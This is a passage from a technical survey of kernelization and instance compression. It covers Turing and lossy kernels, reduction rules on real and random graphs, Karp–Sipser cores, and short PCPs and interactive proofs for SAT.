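The counting argument fails if the number of questions can be any polynomial in n. In 2021, Fluschnik and colleagues called finding a general replacement based on standard assumptions a central open problem. They suggest that one reason for the difficulty is that an algorithm can reverse an oracle's answers, so a single question to a SAT oracle reveals whether a formula is unsatisfiable. Such questions make NP and coNP equally easy, while the usual assumption is about a difference between them.

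*Hierarchies of Inefficient Kernelizability* (2011) takes a different approach, similar to the theory of NP-completeness. It sorts problems into classes using polynomial parameter transformations, which carry lower bounds for ordinary kernels from one problem to another and also preserve polynomial Turing kernels. If one of the hardest problems in a class had a polynomial Turing kernel, every problem in that class would have one. Connected Vertex Cover, in which the chosen vertices must also form a connected piece of the graph, is among the hardest problems in the main class. The conjecture that none of these hardest problems has a polynomial Turing kernel does not follow from any standard assumption. The evidence for it is that if one of them had such a kernel, many different problems would too.

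Some separations can be proved without complexity assumptions. *A Hierarchy of Polynomial Kernels* (Witteveen, Bottesch and Torenvliet, 2019) proves that Turing kernels are more powerful than both ordinary kernels and kernels that must fix all their questions in advance. The proofs use diagonalization, which constructs a problem on which every algorithm of a given type fails. For natural problems, the paper's separations still rely on complexity assumptions.

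The best-known unsettled case is k-Path. Asking about each connected piece separately would undo the merging that rules out an ordinary kernel, but a single piece can still be arbitrarily large. Fluschnik and colleagues list the closely related problem of finding a long cycle in a planar graph among the few problems known to have a polynomial Turing kernel but no polynomial kernel. In 2017, Bart Jansen, Marcin Pilipczuk and Marcin Wrochna gave polynomial Turing kernels for k-Path on the much wider class of graphs that exclude some fixed graph as a topological minor. They described the question for all graphs as one of the main open problems in the area.

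### A core for approximate solutions

If a core is still too large to solve exactly, a user might try a heuristic. But an ordinary kernel preserves only the yes-or-no answer, so a good approximate solution to the core may provide no information about the original instance. *Lossy Kernelization* (Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a definition that avoids this problem.

A lossy kernel with loss factor α ≥ 1 consists of two polynomial-time algorithms. The reduction algorithm turns the original instance into a core whose size depends only on the parameter. The solution-lifting algorithm takes the original instance, the core and any solution to the core, and returns a solution to the original. If the solution to the core is within a factor c of the best one, the lifted solution must be within a factor c × α of the best solution to the original. With α = 1.1, solving the core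 exactly gives a solution to the original at most 10 percent worse than the best, and a core solution that is 20 percent worse than the best gives one at most 32 percent worse. When k is the size of the solution sought, the definition treats all solutions with more than k vertices as equally bad.

If a polynomial-time algorithm finds solutions within a factor α, a lossy kernel with that factor is trivial, because the lifting algorithm can compute a solution without using the core. Conversely, a lossy kernel of constant size with factor α gives a polynomial-time algorithm with the same factor, since solving the core takes constant time. Lossy kernels are therefore interesting when α is smaller than the best factor a polynomial-time algorithm can reach.

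### Connected Vertex Cover

Connected Vertex Cover is a good example. Some polynomial-time algorithms find a connected cover at most twice as large as the smallest. Getting within a factor of 1.9 is NP-hard because it is NP-hard for ordinary Vertex Cover. To reduce that problem to the connected version, add a vertex joined to all the others. Including this vertex in any cover makes the cover connected and only one vertex larger. Connected Vertex Cover has a kernel with at most 2ᵏ vertices, but it has no polynomial kernel unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly. Lokshtanov and colleagues nevertheless gave a polynomial lossy kernel for every α > 1.

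As in Buss's kernel for Vertex Cover, every solution of at most k vertices contains all the hubs, meaning the vertices of degree greater than k. Buss's rule would delete the hubs, but here the solution still has to connect them. If a non-hub vertex has only hubs as neighbors, the hubs cover all its edges, so the only reason to choose it is to link hubs together. Such vertices can link up to 2ᵏ different groups of hubs, and it is hard to know in advance which links a solution will need.

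The lossy kernel allows a choice that may be suboptimal when a linking vertex has many hubs as neighbors. For α = 1.1, the algorithm looks for a linking vertex v with at least 11 neighboring hubs. It puts v and those hubs into the solution and merges them into a single vertex w. It then attaches k new vertices to w, each by a single edge, to force w into every small cover. Finally, if v has D neighbors, the algorithm lowers k by D − 1.

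Every small solution must include the D hubs, so at most one added vertex, v, is unnecessary. Suppose D is 11 and the best solution to the core has 5 vertices, including w. The lifting algorithm replaces w with v and the 11 hubs, which gives 16 vertices. The best solution to the original graph has at least 15. If it had 14 or fewer, merging its 11 hubs into w would give the core a solution with at most 4.

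Repeating a lossy step usually multiplies the losses. Ten steps that each lose 10 percent could make a solution 2.6 times as large as the best one. Here the total loss stays within 10 percent however often the algorithm applies the rule, because each wasted vertex comes with at least ten others that the best solution also needs.

A second rule, which loses nothing, deletes a vertex if it has at least k + 1 twins, meaning vertices with exactly the same neighbors and no edges to it. If a solution of at most k vertices contains the deleted vertex, it leaves out at least one of the twins and can use that twin instead.

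In general, the merging rule applies to linking vertices with at least d hubs as neighbors, where d is α/(α − 1), rounded up. Afterwards every linking vertex has fewer than d neighbors, so the number of different neighborhoods is O(k^(d−1)), and at most k + 1 vertices share each one. There are at most k hubs and O(k²) other vertices. The size of the core therefore depends heavily on the permitted loss:

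| Permitted loss | Vertices in the core |
|---|---|
| 50% | O(k³) |
| 25% | O(k⁵) |
| 10% | O(k¹¹) |
| 1% | O(k¹⁰¹) |

Ignoring constant factors, k¹¹ drops below the exact kernel's 2ᵏ only at k = 67. The 2026 journal version of *Lossy Kernelization*, by Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues, still lists as an open problem whether the exponent can stay fixed as the loss shrinks.

The exponents can be much larger for other problems. In Steiner Tree with edge costs, the goal is to find the cheapest tree connecting a given set of terminals, and the parameter is the number of terminals. When q is a power of two, any such tree can be replaced by pieces that each connect at most q terminals, which raises the total cost by at most a fraction 1/log₂ q. The lossy kernel finds the cheapest tree for every group of at most q terminals, deletes all vertices outside these trees, and rounds the costs. Keeping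 the loss from splitting the tree to 10 percent, even before rounding, requires groups of up to 1,024 terminals, so the exponent is at least about a thousand.

### Problems that resist a lossy core

Lokshtanov and colleagues proved that Longest Path, the optimization version of k-Path, has no polynomial lossy kernel for any constant approximation factor α, however large, unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly.

Their proof starts from a result about approximation. For any constant α, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a path of length k from graphs whose longest path is shorter than k/α, even when every input is guaranteed to be one or the other. Placing t such graphs side by side preserves the gap. The combined graph has a path of length k if any of the t graphs does, and otherwise its longest path is shorter than k/α.

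Suppose there were a polynomial lossy kernel. A polynomial-time algorithm could shrink the combined graph, send the core to an all-powerful partner, receive the best path in the core, and lift it back. The lifted path would have length at least k/α exactly when one of the t graphs had a path of length k. For large t, the algorithm would send fewer than t bits, which Dell and van Melkebeek's limit on such conversations rules out. The proof uses a conversation rather than an OR-distillation because the lifting algorithm needs the original graphs, which the algorithm does not send to its partner.

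The same argument shows that Clique measured by maximum degree has no polynomial lossy kernel, since cliques are also NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. Yet the problem has a simple polynomial Turing kernel. Connected Vertex Cover has polynomial lossy kernels, but the 2011 conjecture implies that it has no polynomial Turing kernel. So neither relaxation is likely to contain the other.

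Set Cover, measured by the number of elements, has no polynomial lossy kernel with constant loss either, under the usual assumption. For Hitting Set with the same parameter, Lokshtanov and colleagues based their bound on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation of that hypothesis does not undermine the bound, because their detailed theorem relies on a much weaker assumption. A polynomial lossy kernel with constant loss would give a SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^o(1)) steps on n variables, far fewer than the new algorithms take.

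The 2026 version of *Lossy Kernelization* lists as open whether Directed Feedback Vertex Set has a polynomial lossy kernel with constant loss. Unless P = NP, OpenAI's hardness result for approximating the problem rules out only cores of constant size. For the problem of deleting k vertices to make a graph planar, Jansen and Michał Włodarczyk found a polynomial lossy kernel with constant loss.

### Using both relaxations

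Some problems become easier to shrink when preprocessing may ask several questions and lose some accuracy. Independent Set parameterized by treewidth has no polynomial kernel, but Lokshtanov and colleagues report that Hols, Kratsch and Pieterse found polynomial lossy Turing kernels for it with any loss factor above 1. Lokshtanov and colleagues list as an open problem whether computing treewidth itself has a polynomial lossy kernel, or even a polynomial lossy Turing kernel, with constant loss.

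Another example is deleting k vertices so that the remaining graph has treewidth at most t. This is Vertex Cover for t = 0 and Feedback Vertex Set for t = 1, and both have quadratic kernels. The STACS 2026 conference talk *protrusion decompositions revisited* cites a proof that the exponent has to grow for larger t: under the usual assumption, no kernel has size g(t) × k^(t/2−δ) for any function g and any δ > 0. With t = 100, this rules out every exponent below 50. But Roohani Sharma and Włodarczyk found a lossy kernel with α = 2 whose size is g(t) × k⁶ for every t. They then reduced the loss to any factor above 1 by allowing a constant number of questions, with an exponent that still does not depend on t.

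### What the user still has to trust

A Turing kernel gives an exact answer if the oracle is always right. When the answer is yes, the user can ask for the clique and check it in the original graph. When it is no, the user has to rely on the oracle's answers to all the questions. In the method that asks about each person's neighborhood, a clique of ℓ people appears in ℓ questions, so the oracle would have to miss it ℓ times. In the vertex cover method, a clique that includes a vertex outside the cover appears in only one question, so a single wrong answer can hide it.

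With a lossy kernel, the user has only one core to solve but must keep the original instance for the lifting step. The user can check the lifted solution, for example by confirming that a proposed cover is connected and touches every edge. This check works even if the solver made mistakes, but it does not show how close the cover is to the smallest one. Any guarantee of closeness relies on both the solver's stated accuracy on the core and the proof that the reduction rules are safe.

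Even a correct solver can leave the original question unanswered. Suppose k is 120, the permitted loss is 10 percent, and the best solution to the core lifts to a connected cover of 108 vertices. The smallest connected cover then has between 99 and 108 vertices, so the user still doesn't know whether 100 are enough.

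## How far do real and random instances shrink?

Lower bounds on kernel size apply to the worst case, so fast rules may still shrink many instances to almost nothing. Experiments show how often this happens on real data, and we can sometimes calculate it for random instances.

### Covering trains by stations

In 1998 Karsten Weihe studied how to choose as few stations as possible so that every train stops at one of them. This is a hitting set problem in which each train's list of stops is a set. He used two rules:

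- If every train that stops at station B also stops at station A, delete B, because A is at least as good a choice.
- If all of one train's stops are also stops of a second train, delete the second train, because any station that covers the first train also covers the second.

Suppose four trains stop at {A, B, C}, {B, C, D}, {C, D} and {D, E}. Every train that stops at A or B also stops at C, and the only train that stops at E also stops at D. Deleting A, B and E leaves {C}, {C, D}, {C, D} and {D}. The second rule then deletes both {C, D} trains, which leaves {C} and {D}, so the best choice is C and D.

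On the German railroad network, the rules left a core small enough to solve by brute force. Bläsius, Fischbeck and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Data Reduction in Public Transportation Networks*, found the same on 12 transport networks. A solver can treat the connected pieces of a core separately, so they measured the largest piece, which contained between 0.1 and 8.3 percent of the stations.

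| Network | Stations before | Stations in the largest remaining piece |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 22,535 | about 380 |
| Athens | 5,729 | about 270 |
| St. Petersburg | 4,264 | about 350 |
| Luxembourg | 2,484 | about 5 |
| German railways | 514 | 1 |

Weihe's rules do not guarantee any bound on the size of the core. If a network has two hubs and a million small stations, with one shuttle train between each small station and each hub, neither rule applies, even though the two hubs cover all two million trains. Buss's high-degree rule, with k = 2, would put both hubs in the solution immediately.

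On 12 real transport networks, however, *Optimal-size problem kernels for d-Hitting Set in linear time and space* (2020) found that Weihe's rules, which have no guaranteed size bound, left far smaller cores than two kernelization algorithms that do. Adding those two algorithms to Weihe's rules removed nothing more. Their proven bounds grow like kᵈ, where d is the size of the largest set. A typical connection in the networks Bläsius and colleagues studied has about 20 stops, so even for k = 10 the bound is at least on the order of 10²⁰.

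### Why transport networks shrink

Bläsius and colleagues attribute the small cores mainly to locality, meaning that two stations on the same line are likely to share another line as well. They generated artificial networks of about 2,000 stations with adjustable locality. With high locality, the rules solved the instances completely, even when all stations were equally important. With low locality, up to half the stations remained when the average station was on two lines, and almost all remained when it was on five.

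How far the rules shrink an instance depends on the train lines as well as the track map. On any connected map without dead ends, the rules leave only one station if every line passes through that station, but they delete nothing if each line runs back and forth between two neighboring stations.

Mecke and Wagner, in *Solving Geometric Covering Problems by Data Reduction*, studied where to add stops to the German rail network so that every settlement has one within a given distance. When they counted existing stations, the data reduction rules always reduced the problem almost to triviality. A single railway line where all stops cost the same suggests why. Each settlement can use any stop on a certain stretch of the line. On the stretch that ends first, the last possible stop serves every settlement that an earlier stop would serve, so the rules delete the earlier stops. Repeating this solves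 the whole line.

Mecke and Wagner then randomly removed links between settlements and stops from artificial instances of this kind. With 10 percent of the links removed, the rules still shrank the instances about tenfold, but with 20 percent removed, they shrank them only about twofold.

Weihe's rules remain in use. UzL won the exact hitting set track of the 2025 PACE challenge, an annual programming competition for solvers of hard problems. It applies four reduction rules, including both of Weihe's, before it starts searching. *Optimization Techniques for Solving the Minimum Red–Blue Separating Set Problem* (2026) tested UzL on the problem of finding the fewest words that distinguish every human-written text in a collection from every AI-written one. On ten variants of the data, the share that the rules removed ranged from 13 to 94 percent. According to the paper, such rules should remove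 almost nothing from the standard instances, which have between 10,800 and 72,750 sets.

### Large networks

The most detailed recent measurements concern Maximum Weight Independent Set, the problem of choosing vertices with the largest possible total weight and no edges among them. The vertices left out form a minimum-weight vertex cover, so solving one problem solves the other. In *Accelerating Reductions Using Graph Neural Networks and a New Concurrent Local Search*, Großmann, Langedal and Schulz (2024) applied about twenty reduction rules to road maps, social networks and other graphs, using random weights where the data had none.

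| Graph | Vertices before | Vertices after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveJournal, a social network | 4,847,571 | 1,715 | 23 seconds |
| California roads | 1,965,206 | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Pokec, a social network | 1,632,803 | 782,676 | 11 minutes |
| Map labels in Kentucky | 19,095 | 15,943 | 25 minutes |
| Amazon truck routes | 863,368 | 855,833 | 61 minutes |

How far graphs shrink depends heavily on the collection. In one collection of 207 graphs, simple rules completely solved 124, and the full method solved 51 of the other 83. Those 83 graphs together kept 4.8 percent of their vertices but 51 percent of their edges, and Pokec alone accounted for more than three-quarters of the remaining vertices. In a separate collection of 37 truck-routing graphs, where vertices are possible routes and edges join routes that share a driver or a load, the rules solved only two and barely shrank most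 of the others.

Whether a solver can solve an instance usually depends on how small the core is. Many exact solvers apply reduction rules, guess whether one vertex belongs to the solution, and then apply the rules again. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Reduction Rules* (2024) reports that such solvers tend to succeed on instances where the rules work well and often fail on others. The winner of the 2019 PACE vertex cover track combined several solvers of this kind.

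Some of the strongest rules are too slow to try on every vertex. Großmann and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network for each of six slow rules to predict where the rule will apply. The program checks the rule's exact conditions at each vertex the network selects, so a wrong prediction can waste time or miss a reduction but can't change the answer. For one rule, the network selected 5 percent of the vertices, including about half of those the rule could reduce.

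| Rules used on the 83 graphs | Vertices left | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast rules only | 5.50% | 37 seconds |
| All rules, tried everywhere | 4.77% | 75 seconds |
| All rules, with learned selection | 4.81% | 45 seconds |

Learned selection thus kept nearly all the benefit of the slow rules with less than a quarter of their extra running time. These figures may overstate the method's performance, because the training data came from the same collection of graphs. On more than half the graphs, skipping the slow rules and starting a local search sooner was the quickest way to a good solution.

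### Presolving integer programs

Solving an integer program means finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities and maximize or minimize a linear expression. Data reduction for integer programs is called presolving. For example, if x and y must each be 0 or 1 and 3x + 5y ≤ 4, then y must be 0. The inequality then holds for either value of x, so the presolver can delete both y and the inequality. After the solver finishes, a "postsolve" step restores y = 0.

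Weihe's rules also fit this description, with one variable for each station and one inequality for each train. *Presolving for GPU-Accelerated First-Order LP Solvers* (2026) describes a presolver for linear programs, whose variables can take fractional values. The presolver breaks complicated reductions into five kinds of simple step and may apply several hundred thousand of these steps to a large problem.

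*Constraint Matters* (2025) combined presolving in the commercial solver Gurobi with a learned reduction. On a set of vertex cover problems, Gurobi's solutions with presolving had an average gap of 7.44 from the best value, and adding the learned reduction brought the gap to 0.00. Presolving still improved the results after the learned method had simplified the problem.

This learned method predicts which inequalities will hold with equality in a good solution and then requires them to do so. If a prediction is wrong, the simplified problem may exclude the best solution, a risk that the method by Großmann and colleagues avoids. The good results are therefore evidence about solution quality on the tested problems, but they do not show that the simplified problem is equivalent to the original.

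### Random graphs and the threshold at e

In *Distributed Reductions for the Maximum Weight Independent Set Problem*, Borowitz, Großmann and Schimek (2025) ran reduction rules on up to 1,024 processors, which let them handle graphs with more than a billion vertices. They also compared three kinds of artificial graph. The rules left less than 0.01 percent of the vertices in random hyperbolic graphs, which have a few vertices with very many neighbors and heavily overlapping neighborhoods. They left 34 percent in random geometric graphs, which join points that lie close together, and 98.1 percent in graphs with edges between uniformly random pairs of vertices.

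Uniformly random graphs can also shrink to almost nothing if they have few enough edges. Richard Karp and Michael Sipser showed this in 1981 with a single rule. The rule takes a leaf, which is a vertex with exactly one neighbor, puts that neighbor in the vertex cover, and deletes both vertices. This is safe because one of the two must cover the edge between them, and the neighbor may cover other edges too. The process also deletes isolated vertices and stops when no leaf remains.

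Suppose a graph has vertices 1 to 8 and edges 1–2, 8–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–7 and 7–5. Vertex 1 is a leaf, so we put vertex 2 in the cover and remove both. Vertex 8 is now isolated, so we remove it too. Vertex 3 has become a leaf, so we put vertex 4 in the cover and remove both. Only the triangle of 5, 6 and 7 remains. Starting with vertex 8 gives the same core, and *The critical Karp–Sipser core of random graphs* (2022) notes that the order of removal never affects the core.

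If the original graph also had an edge between 1 and 8, it would have no leaf, and the rule would delete nothing.

How far a large random graph shrinks depends on its average degree c, the average number of neighbors per vertex. If c is at most e ≈ 2.718, the core contains a negligible fraction of the vertices. Above e, the core's size is proportional to that of the whole graph. *The Exact Rank of Sparse Random Graphs* (2023) shows that below e, the core typically consists of separate cycles, for which a smallest cover is easy to find. The number of vertices in those cycles does not keep growing with the graph. *The critical Karp–Sipser core of Erdős–Rényi random graphs* (Budzinski and Contat, 2024) proves that at c = e, the core of an n-vertex graph has on the order of n^(3/5) vertices.

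The core's size when c is above e follows from a short calculation. Near almost every vertex, a large sparse random graph looks like a tree. For a neighbor reached along an edge, let a be the probability that deletions in the part of the graph beyond that edge turn the neighbor into a leaf, and b the probability that they delete it. The neighbor becomes a leaf if all its further neighbors are deleted, so a = e^(−c(1−b)). It is deleted if at least one of them becomes a leaf, so b = 1 − e^(−ca).

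A vertex stays in the core if none of its neighbors becomes a leaf and at least two of them neither become leaves nor disappear. The probability of this is (1 − a − b)(1 − ca). When c ≤ e, the only solution for a and b has a + b = 1, so the probability is zero. When c > e, there are several solutions, and the process reaches the one with the smallest a.

| Average degree | Vertices left in a random graph |
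|---|---|
| 2.5 | almost none |
| 2.8 | 11% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 77% |

In a graph with a million vertices, raising the average degree from 2.5 to 3 increases the core from a few vertices to about 310,000.

The threshold describes one rule on one kind of graph, and it doesn't mark the point where a problem becomes hard. Karp and Sipser designed the rule for finding a largest set of edges that share no endpoints, a problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve at any average degree. Real networks also differ from random ones. The California road network has an average degree of 2.8 and LiveJournal one of 17.7, yet the larger set of rules solved the first completely and left only 1,715 vertices of the second. *Asymptotic size of the Karp-Sipser Core in Configuration Model* (2025) extends the calculation to random graphs with any distribution of degrees, but such graphs lack the locality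 of a road map.

### What a small core guarantees

Safe rules preserve the answer on every input, but a program can apply them incorrectly. Hoen, Oertel and colleagues had a presolver record a proof that its reductions were correct, which a separate program can check (*Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs*, 2024).

Measurements of past shrinkage help predict how a solver will perform on similar data, such as another city's bus network, but they offer no comparable guarantee about the next input. Someone who knows the rules can often design an instance that the rules leave unchanged, for example by adding an edge so that no leaf remains or by running a separate shuttle on every piece of track. More rules can shrink these instances, but by the one-bit argument, no fast set of rules shrinks every large instance of an NP-hard problem unless P = NP.

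## Can a prover make a large instance checkable through a short proof?

A preprocessing algorithm works without help, but a prover, someone who has already solved the instance, can help a checker confirm the answer even if the checker does not trust the prover. For SAT, this help can be very short. A satisfying assignment for a formula with 50 variables has only 50 bits. But the formula may have a billion clauses, and the checker has to go through all of them to confirm the assignment.

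A certificate is a proof about an instance and can be much shorter than the instance. Let m be the length of the instance and n the length of its certificate, which for SAT is the number of variables. A polynomial kernel shortens the instance itself, which a certificate does not do.

### Reading a proof in a few random places

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a proof that a verifier can test by reading a few of its bits. The verifier has the whole instance and tosses coins to decide where in the proof to look. If the claim is true, some proof always passes. If the claim is false, every proof fails with probability at least 1/2. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, states that *every problem in NP has PCPs of length polynomial in m that a verifier can test by reading a constant number of bits.*

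A satisfying assignment does not allow such a test, because an assignment may satisfy all but one of a billion clauses, and a verifier who looks at twenty random clauses would almost certainly miss the violation. A PCP is written in a redundant code that spreads every error over much of the proof. Polynomials provide such codes. For example, two different polynomials of degree 2, evaluated modulo 101, agree on at most two of the 101 possible inputs, so comparing them at one random input reveals the difference with probability at least 99/101. The verifier also tests whether the proof is close to a valid encoding.

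*Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity* gives a verifier that reads at most 16 bits of the proof and accepts a false claim with probability close to 1/2. If the verifier repeats the test 20 times independently, it reads at most 320 bits and accepts a false claim about once in a million times. But for a formula of m bits, the proof is roughly m³ bits long, or 10¹⁸ bits when m is a million. Later constructions reduced the length to m times a power of log m, which is still longer than the instance. The verifier also has to read the whole instance, because the instance determines which answers to accept.

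### Why the proof cannot be as short as the certificate

Ideally, the proof's length would be polynomial in n and independent of m. Fortnow and Santhanam prove in *Infeasibility of Instance Compression and Succinct PCPs for NP* that SAT has no such PCPs unless coNP ⊆ NP/poly, because they could be used to compress SAT.

Suppose SAT with n variables had PCPs of n² bits, and the verifier read three of those bits. For a formula with 20 variables, the proof would have 400 bits. The compression writes a new formula with one variable for each proof bit. The verifier's coin tosses determine which three bits it reads and which of their eight possible combinations it rejects. For every outcome of the tosses, the compression adds a clause forbidding each rejected combination.

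If the original formula is satisfiable, some proof passes every check, and its bits satisfy the new formula. If the original is unsatisfiable, every proof fails some checks, so no assignment satisfies all the new clauses. There are 10,586,800 ways to choose three of 400 bits, and each choice allows eight possible clauses. The new formula therefore has at most about 85 million clauses, whereas the original may have up to 3.5 billion.

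If the verifier tosses so many coins that listing every outcome would take too long, the compression can pick m² outcomes at random, as Sivaramakrishnan (2012) explains in *Instance Compression and Succint PCP’s for NP*. For an unsatisfiable formula, any given proof passes all of these checks with probability at most 2^(−m²). We can assume that the proof has at most m bits, since otherwise the formula is already short and needs no compression. There are then at most 2ᵐ proofs, so the probability that any of them passes is at most 2^(m−m²). This is small enough that one fixed choice of outcomes works for every formula of length m and can serve as advice.

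Problems with a polynomial kernel, by contrast, have short PCPs. The verifier shrinks the instance to its core, then tests a PCP for the core. For Vertex Cover, the proof's length is polynomial in k, however large the graph is. The same method works for SAT with three literals per clause, because deleting duplicate clauses leaves O(n³) of them. For NP-complete problems, having short PCPs is therefore nearly the same as having a polynomial kernel.

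### Adding a short conversation

The compression works because the prover writes the entire proof in advance. In *Interactive PCP*, Kalai and Raz also let the verifier question the prover. The prover first encodes the satisfying assignment as a string of length polynomial in n. The prover and verifier then exchange a number of bits polynomial in log m, and the verifier reads one bit of the string. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability close to 1 and a false one with probability at most slightly above 1/2, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

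The result applies to constant-depth formulas, which have a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or". A list of clauses has two layers, so the result covers SAT. Reductions extend it to Clique and Vertex Cover.

The conversation can be short because the verifier combines all the clauses into one claim. Each clause has the value 1 if the assignment violates it and 0 if not, and the claim concerns the sum of these values over a random selection of clauses. If the assignment violates even one clause, the sum is odd with probability 1/2, so a single sum tests all the clauses, however many there are. Kalai and Raz choose the clauses with an error-correcting code, so the verifier can describe the selection in few bits.

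The prover must then show that the sum is even, using a method that requires polynomials of low degree. A polynomial that exactly represents a clause with 5,000 literals has degree 5,000. Kalai and Raz therefore approximate long clauses with a technique of Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky. For example, one can choose 30 random groups of the clause's literals and count the clause as true if some group contains an odd number of true literals. A false clause is never counted as true, and a true clause is counted as true with probability 1 − 2⁻³⁰. The approximating polynomial has degree only 30. For a million clauses, the chance of wrongly counting any satisfied clause as violated is below 0.1 percent. This error is why the verifier occasionally rejects a true claim.

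This does not give a compression, because the new formula would need variables for the prover's replies to every possible series of questions, and the number of such series can exceed any polynomial in m.

The string depends only on the assignment, not the formula, so a prover can commit to it before knowing what it will have to prove. Kalai and Raz imagine a chess contest between secret formulas. Each entrant publishes a commitment to a formula before the contest and afterward proves that this formula, rather than a team of grandmasters, chose all the moves. The number of moves affects the length of this proof only through its logarithm.

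### Conversations about quantified formulas

Interaction also helps with claims that have no known short certificates. A quantified formula expresses a claim such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which the formula holds". If every quantifier is "for every", the claim can be that a list of clauses is unsatisfiable, meaning that every assignment violates at least one clause. In *Instance Compression for the Polynomial Hierarchy and Beyond*, Chakraborty and Santhanam adapted a well-known protocol to prove such claims in a conversation of length polynomial in the number of variables n.

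An example is the claim that for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true. Its clauses are (x or y) and (not x or not y). The protocol represents true as 1 and false as 0, and translates "not a" into 1 − a, "a and b" into ab, and "a or b" into 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The clauses together become p(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy). "For every" combines the values at 0 and 1 with the formula for "and", and "there is" combines them with the formula for "or". All calculations are modulo a prime, here 101.

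1. The prover sends the polynomial for "there is a y", which is 1 − x + x². The verifier confirms that its values at 0 and 1 multiply to 1. It then picks a random x, say 7, for which the polynomial equals 43.
2. The prover sends p(7, y) = 7 − 55y + 42y². Its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and −6, and combining them like "or" gives 43, as it should. The verifier picks a random y, say 10, for which the polynomial equals 3,657, or 21 modulo 101.
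3. The verifier computes p(7, 10) directly from the formula, also gets 21, and accepts.

If the claim were false, the true polynomial would fail the first test, so the prover would have to send a different one. The two polynomials would agree on at most two inputs, so after the random x is chosen, the prover would almost always have to defend another false claim. The same would happen with y, and the verifier would detect the false claim when computing the last value.

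In longer formulas, each quantifier can double the polynomial's degree, which could reach 2⁵⁰ after 50 quantifiers. The protocol therefore adds steps that make the polynomial linear in each variable without changing its values when the variables are 0 or 1. The protocol then takes O(n²) steps in total.

Chakraborty and Santhanam assume that every message is a polynomial of degree at most 2, but this isn't true of the last few steps, which deal with the formula's own polynomial. A variable that occurs 10,000 times can have degree 10,000 there, so the messages would grow with m. Their conclusion still holds, because a known protocol that checks the formula one layer at a time keeps all messages short.

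Every unsatisfiable formula can be proved unsatisfiable through a short conversation, although under the standard assumption not all of them have short certificates. The conversation works because the prover must commit to each polynomial before learning the verifier's next random number. The verifier still needs the whole formula for the last step and runs in time polynomial in m.

Chakraborty and Santhanam could not extend their protocol to circuits, which can reuse intermediate results. The degree of a circuit's polynomial can be exponential in m, which would make the numbers in the messages too long.

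### Provers with limited computing power

The proofs so far are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. An argument is a proof system that is secure only against provers with limited computing power. *Are PCPs Inherent in Efficient Arguments?* (Rothblum and Vadhan, 2010) traces the standard construction to Joe Kilian's 1992 work. The prover writes a full PCP but, instead of sending it, hashes its bits in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The verifier receives the root and asks for a few randomly chosen bits of the PCP. The prover sends each bit with the neighboring hashes on its path to the root, so the verifier can confirm that the bit belongs to the PCP the prover committed to.

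For a PCP with a trillion bits, each path has 40 hashes. With 256-bit hashes, opening 320 places takes about 410 kilobytes. The method relies on collision-resistant hash functions, because a prover who could find two inputs with the same hash could change the proof after seeing the questions.

Bronfman and Rothblum, in *PCPs and Instance Compression from a Cryptographic Lens* (2022), used similar tools to get around the limit on compression. Their *computational instance compression* turns an instance into one of length polynomial in n and log m such that

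- a true instance stays true,
- if the original is false, no efficient algorithm can find a certificate for the short instance, although one may exist, and
- anyone who has a certificate for the original can quickly compute one for the short instance.

Without the last condition, an algorithm could ignore its input and always return a fixed true formula whose satisfying assignment nobody can find.

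The construction starts with a three-part proof string: the certificate, a short argument that the certificate is valid, and a PCP showing that a verifier would accept this argument. The PCP's length depends on how long it takes to verify the argument, which normally requires reading the whole instance. To avoid this, the verifier encodes the instance in advance, hashes it into a tree, and keeps only the root. Verifying the argument then requires only a few positions of the encoded instance and their paths in the tree. This keeps the string short, and the algorithm turns the checks on it into clauses as Fortnow and Santhanam do.

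The proof strings are useful by themselves. Suppose someone claims that three numbers in a list of a billion add up to zero. Their positions take about 90 bits to write down. A standard PCP would be at least about as long as the list, but the length of Bronfman and Rothblum's string is polynomial in the logarithm of the list's length.

The method assumes that the learning with errors problem is hard, even for algorithms with certain sub-exponential running times. The problem is to recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. The method needs this strong assumption because a cheating prover could try any of the 2ⁿ possible certificates, so the chance of success with each must be far below 2⁻ⁿ. It also needs a common reference string, a random string that everyone can see. The guarantee covers instances chosen before the reference string.

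One application is to compress t formulas into a single short one that preserves, in this weaker sense, whether at least one of them is satisfiable. The certificate is an assignment for one of the formulas, so its length does not grow with t. For AND, where all the formulas must be satisfiable, the certificate must include an assignment for each. With a million formulas of 50 variables each, the certificate has 50 million bits, so a bound polynomial in its length does not guarantee useful compression. Bronfman and Rothblum left the AND case open. They mention folding schemes, which achieve a kind of AND-compression but require the prover to take part in the compression.

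### What a short yes-instance is worth

In computational compression, satisfiable formulas compress to satisfiable formulas, so if the short formula is unsatisfiable, the original is too. A satisfying assignment for the short formula is reliable evidence that the original is satisfiable only if someone with limited computing power found it. Exhaustive search might find one even when the original is unsatisfiable. This is a problem for Harnik and Naor's idea of storing hard instances for later, which Bronfman and Rothblum call the main application of instance compression.

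Arnon, Ben-David and Yogev (2024) show in *Instance Compression, Revisited* that this weakness is unavoidable. They consider a stronger requirement, that no efficient algorithm can find a false instance whose compressed version is true. A compression of SAT that met this requirement would imply coNP ⊆ NP/poly, even if the requirement were relaxed to let such algorithms succeed almost every time.

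They also asked whether the owner of a certificate can discard the original instance and later convert the certificate using only the short instance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computational compression allows this, so the owner has to convert the certificate before discarding the original.

Arnon and colleagues found a version of compression that revives Harnik and Naor's plan to build collision-resistant hash functions from one-way functions. In this version, the adversary may choose the false instance after seeing the reference string. If one-way functions exist, such a compression exists exactly when collision-resistant hash functions do. Nobody has built either from one-way functions alone.

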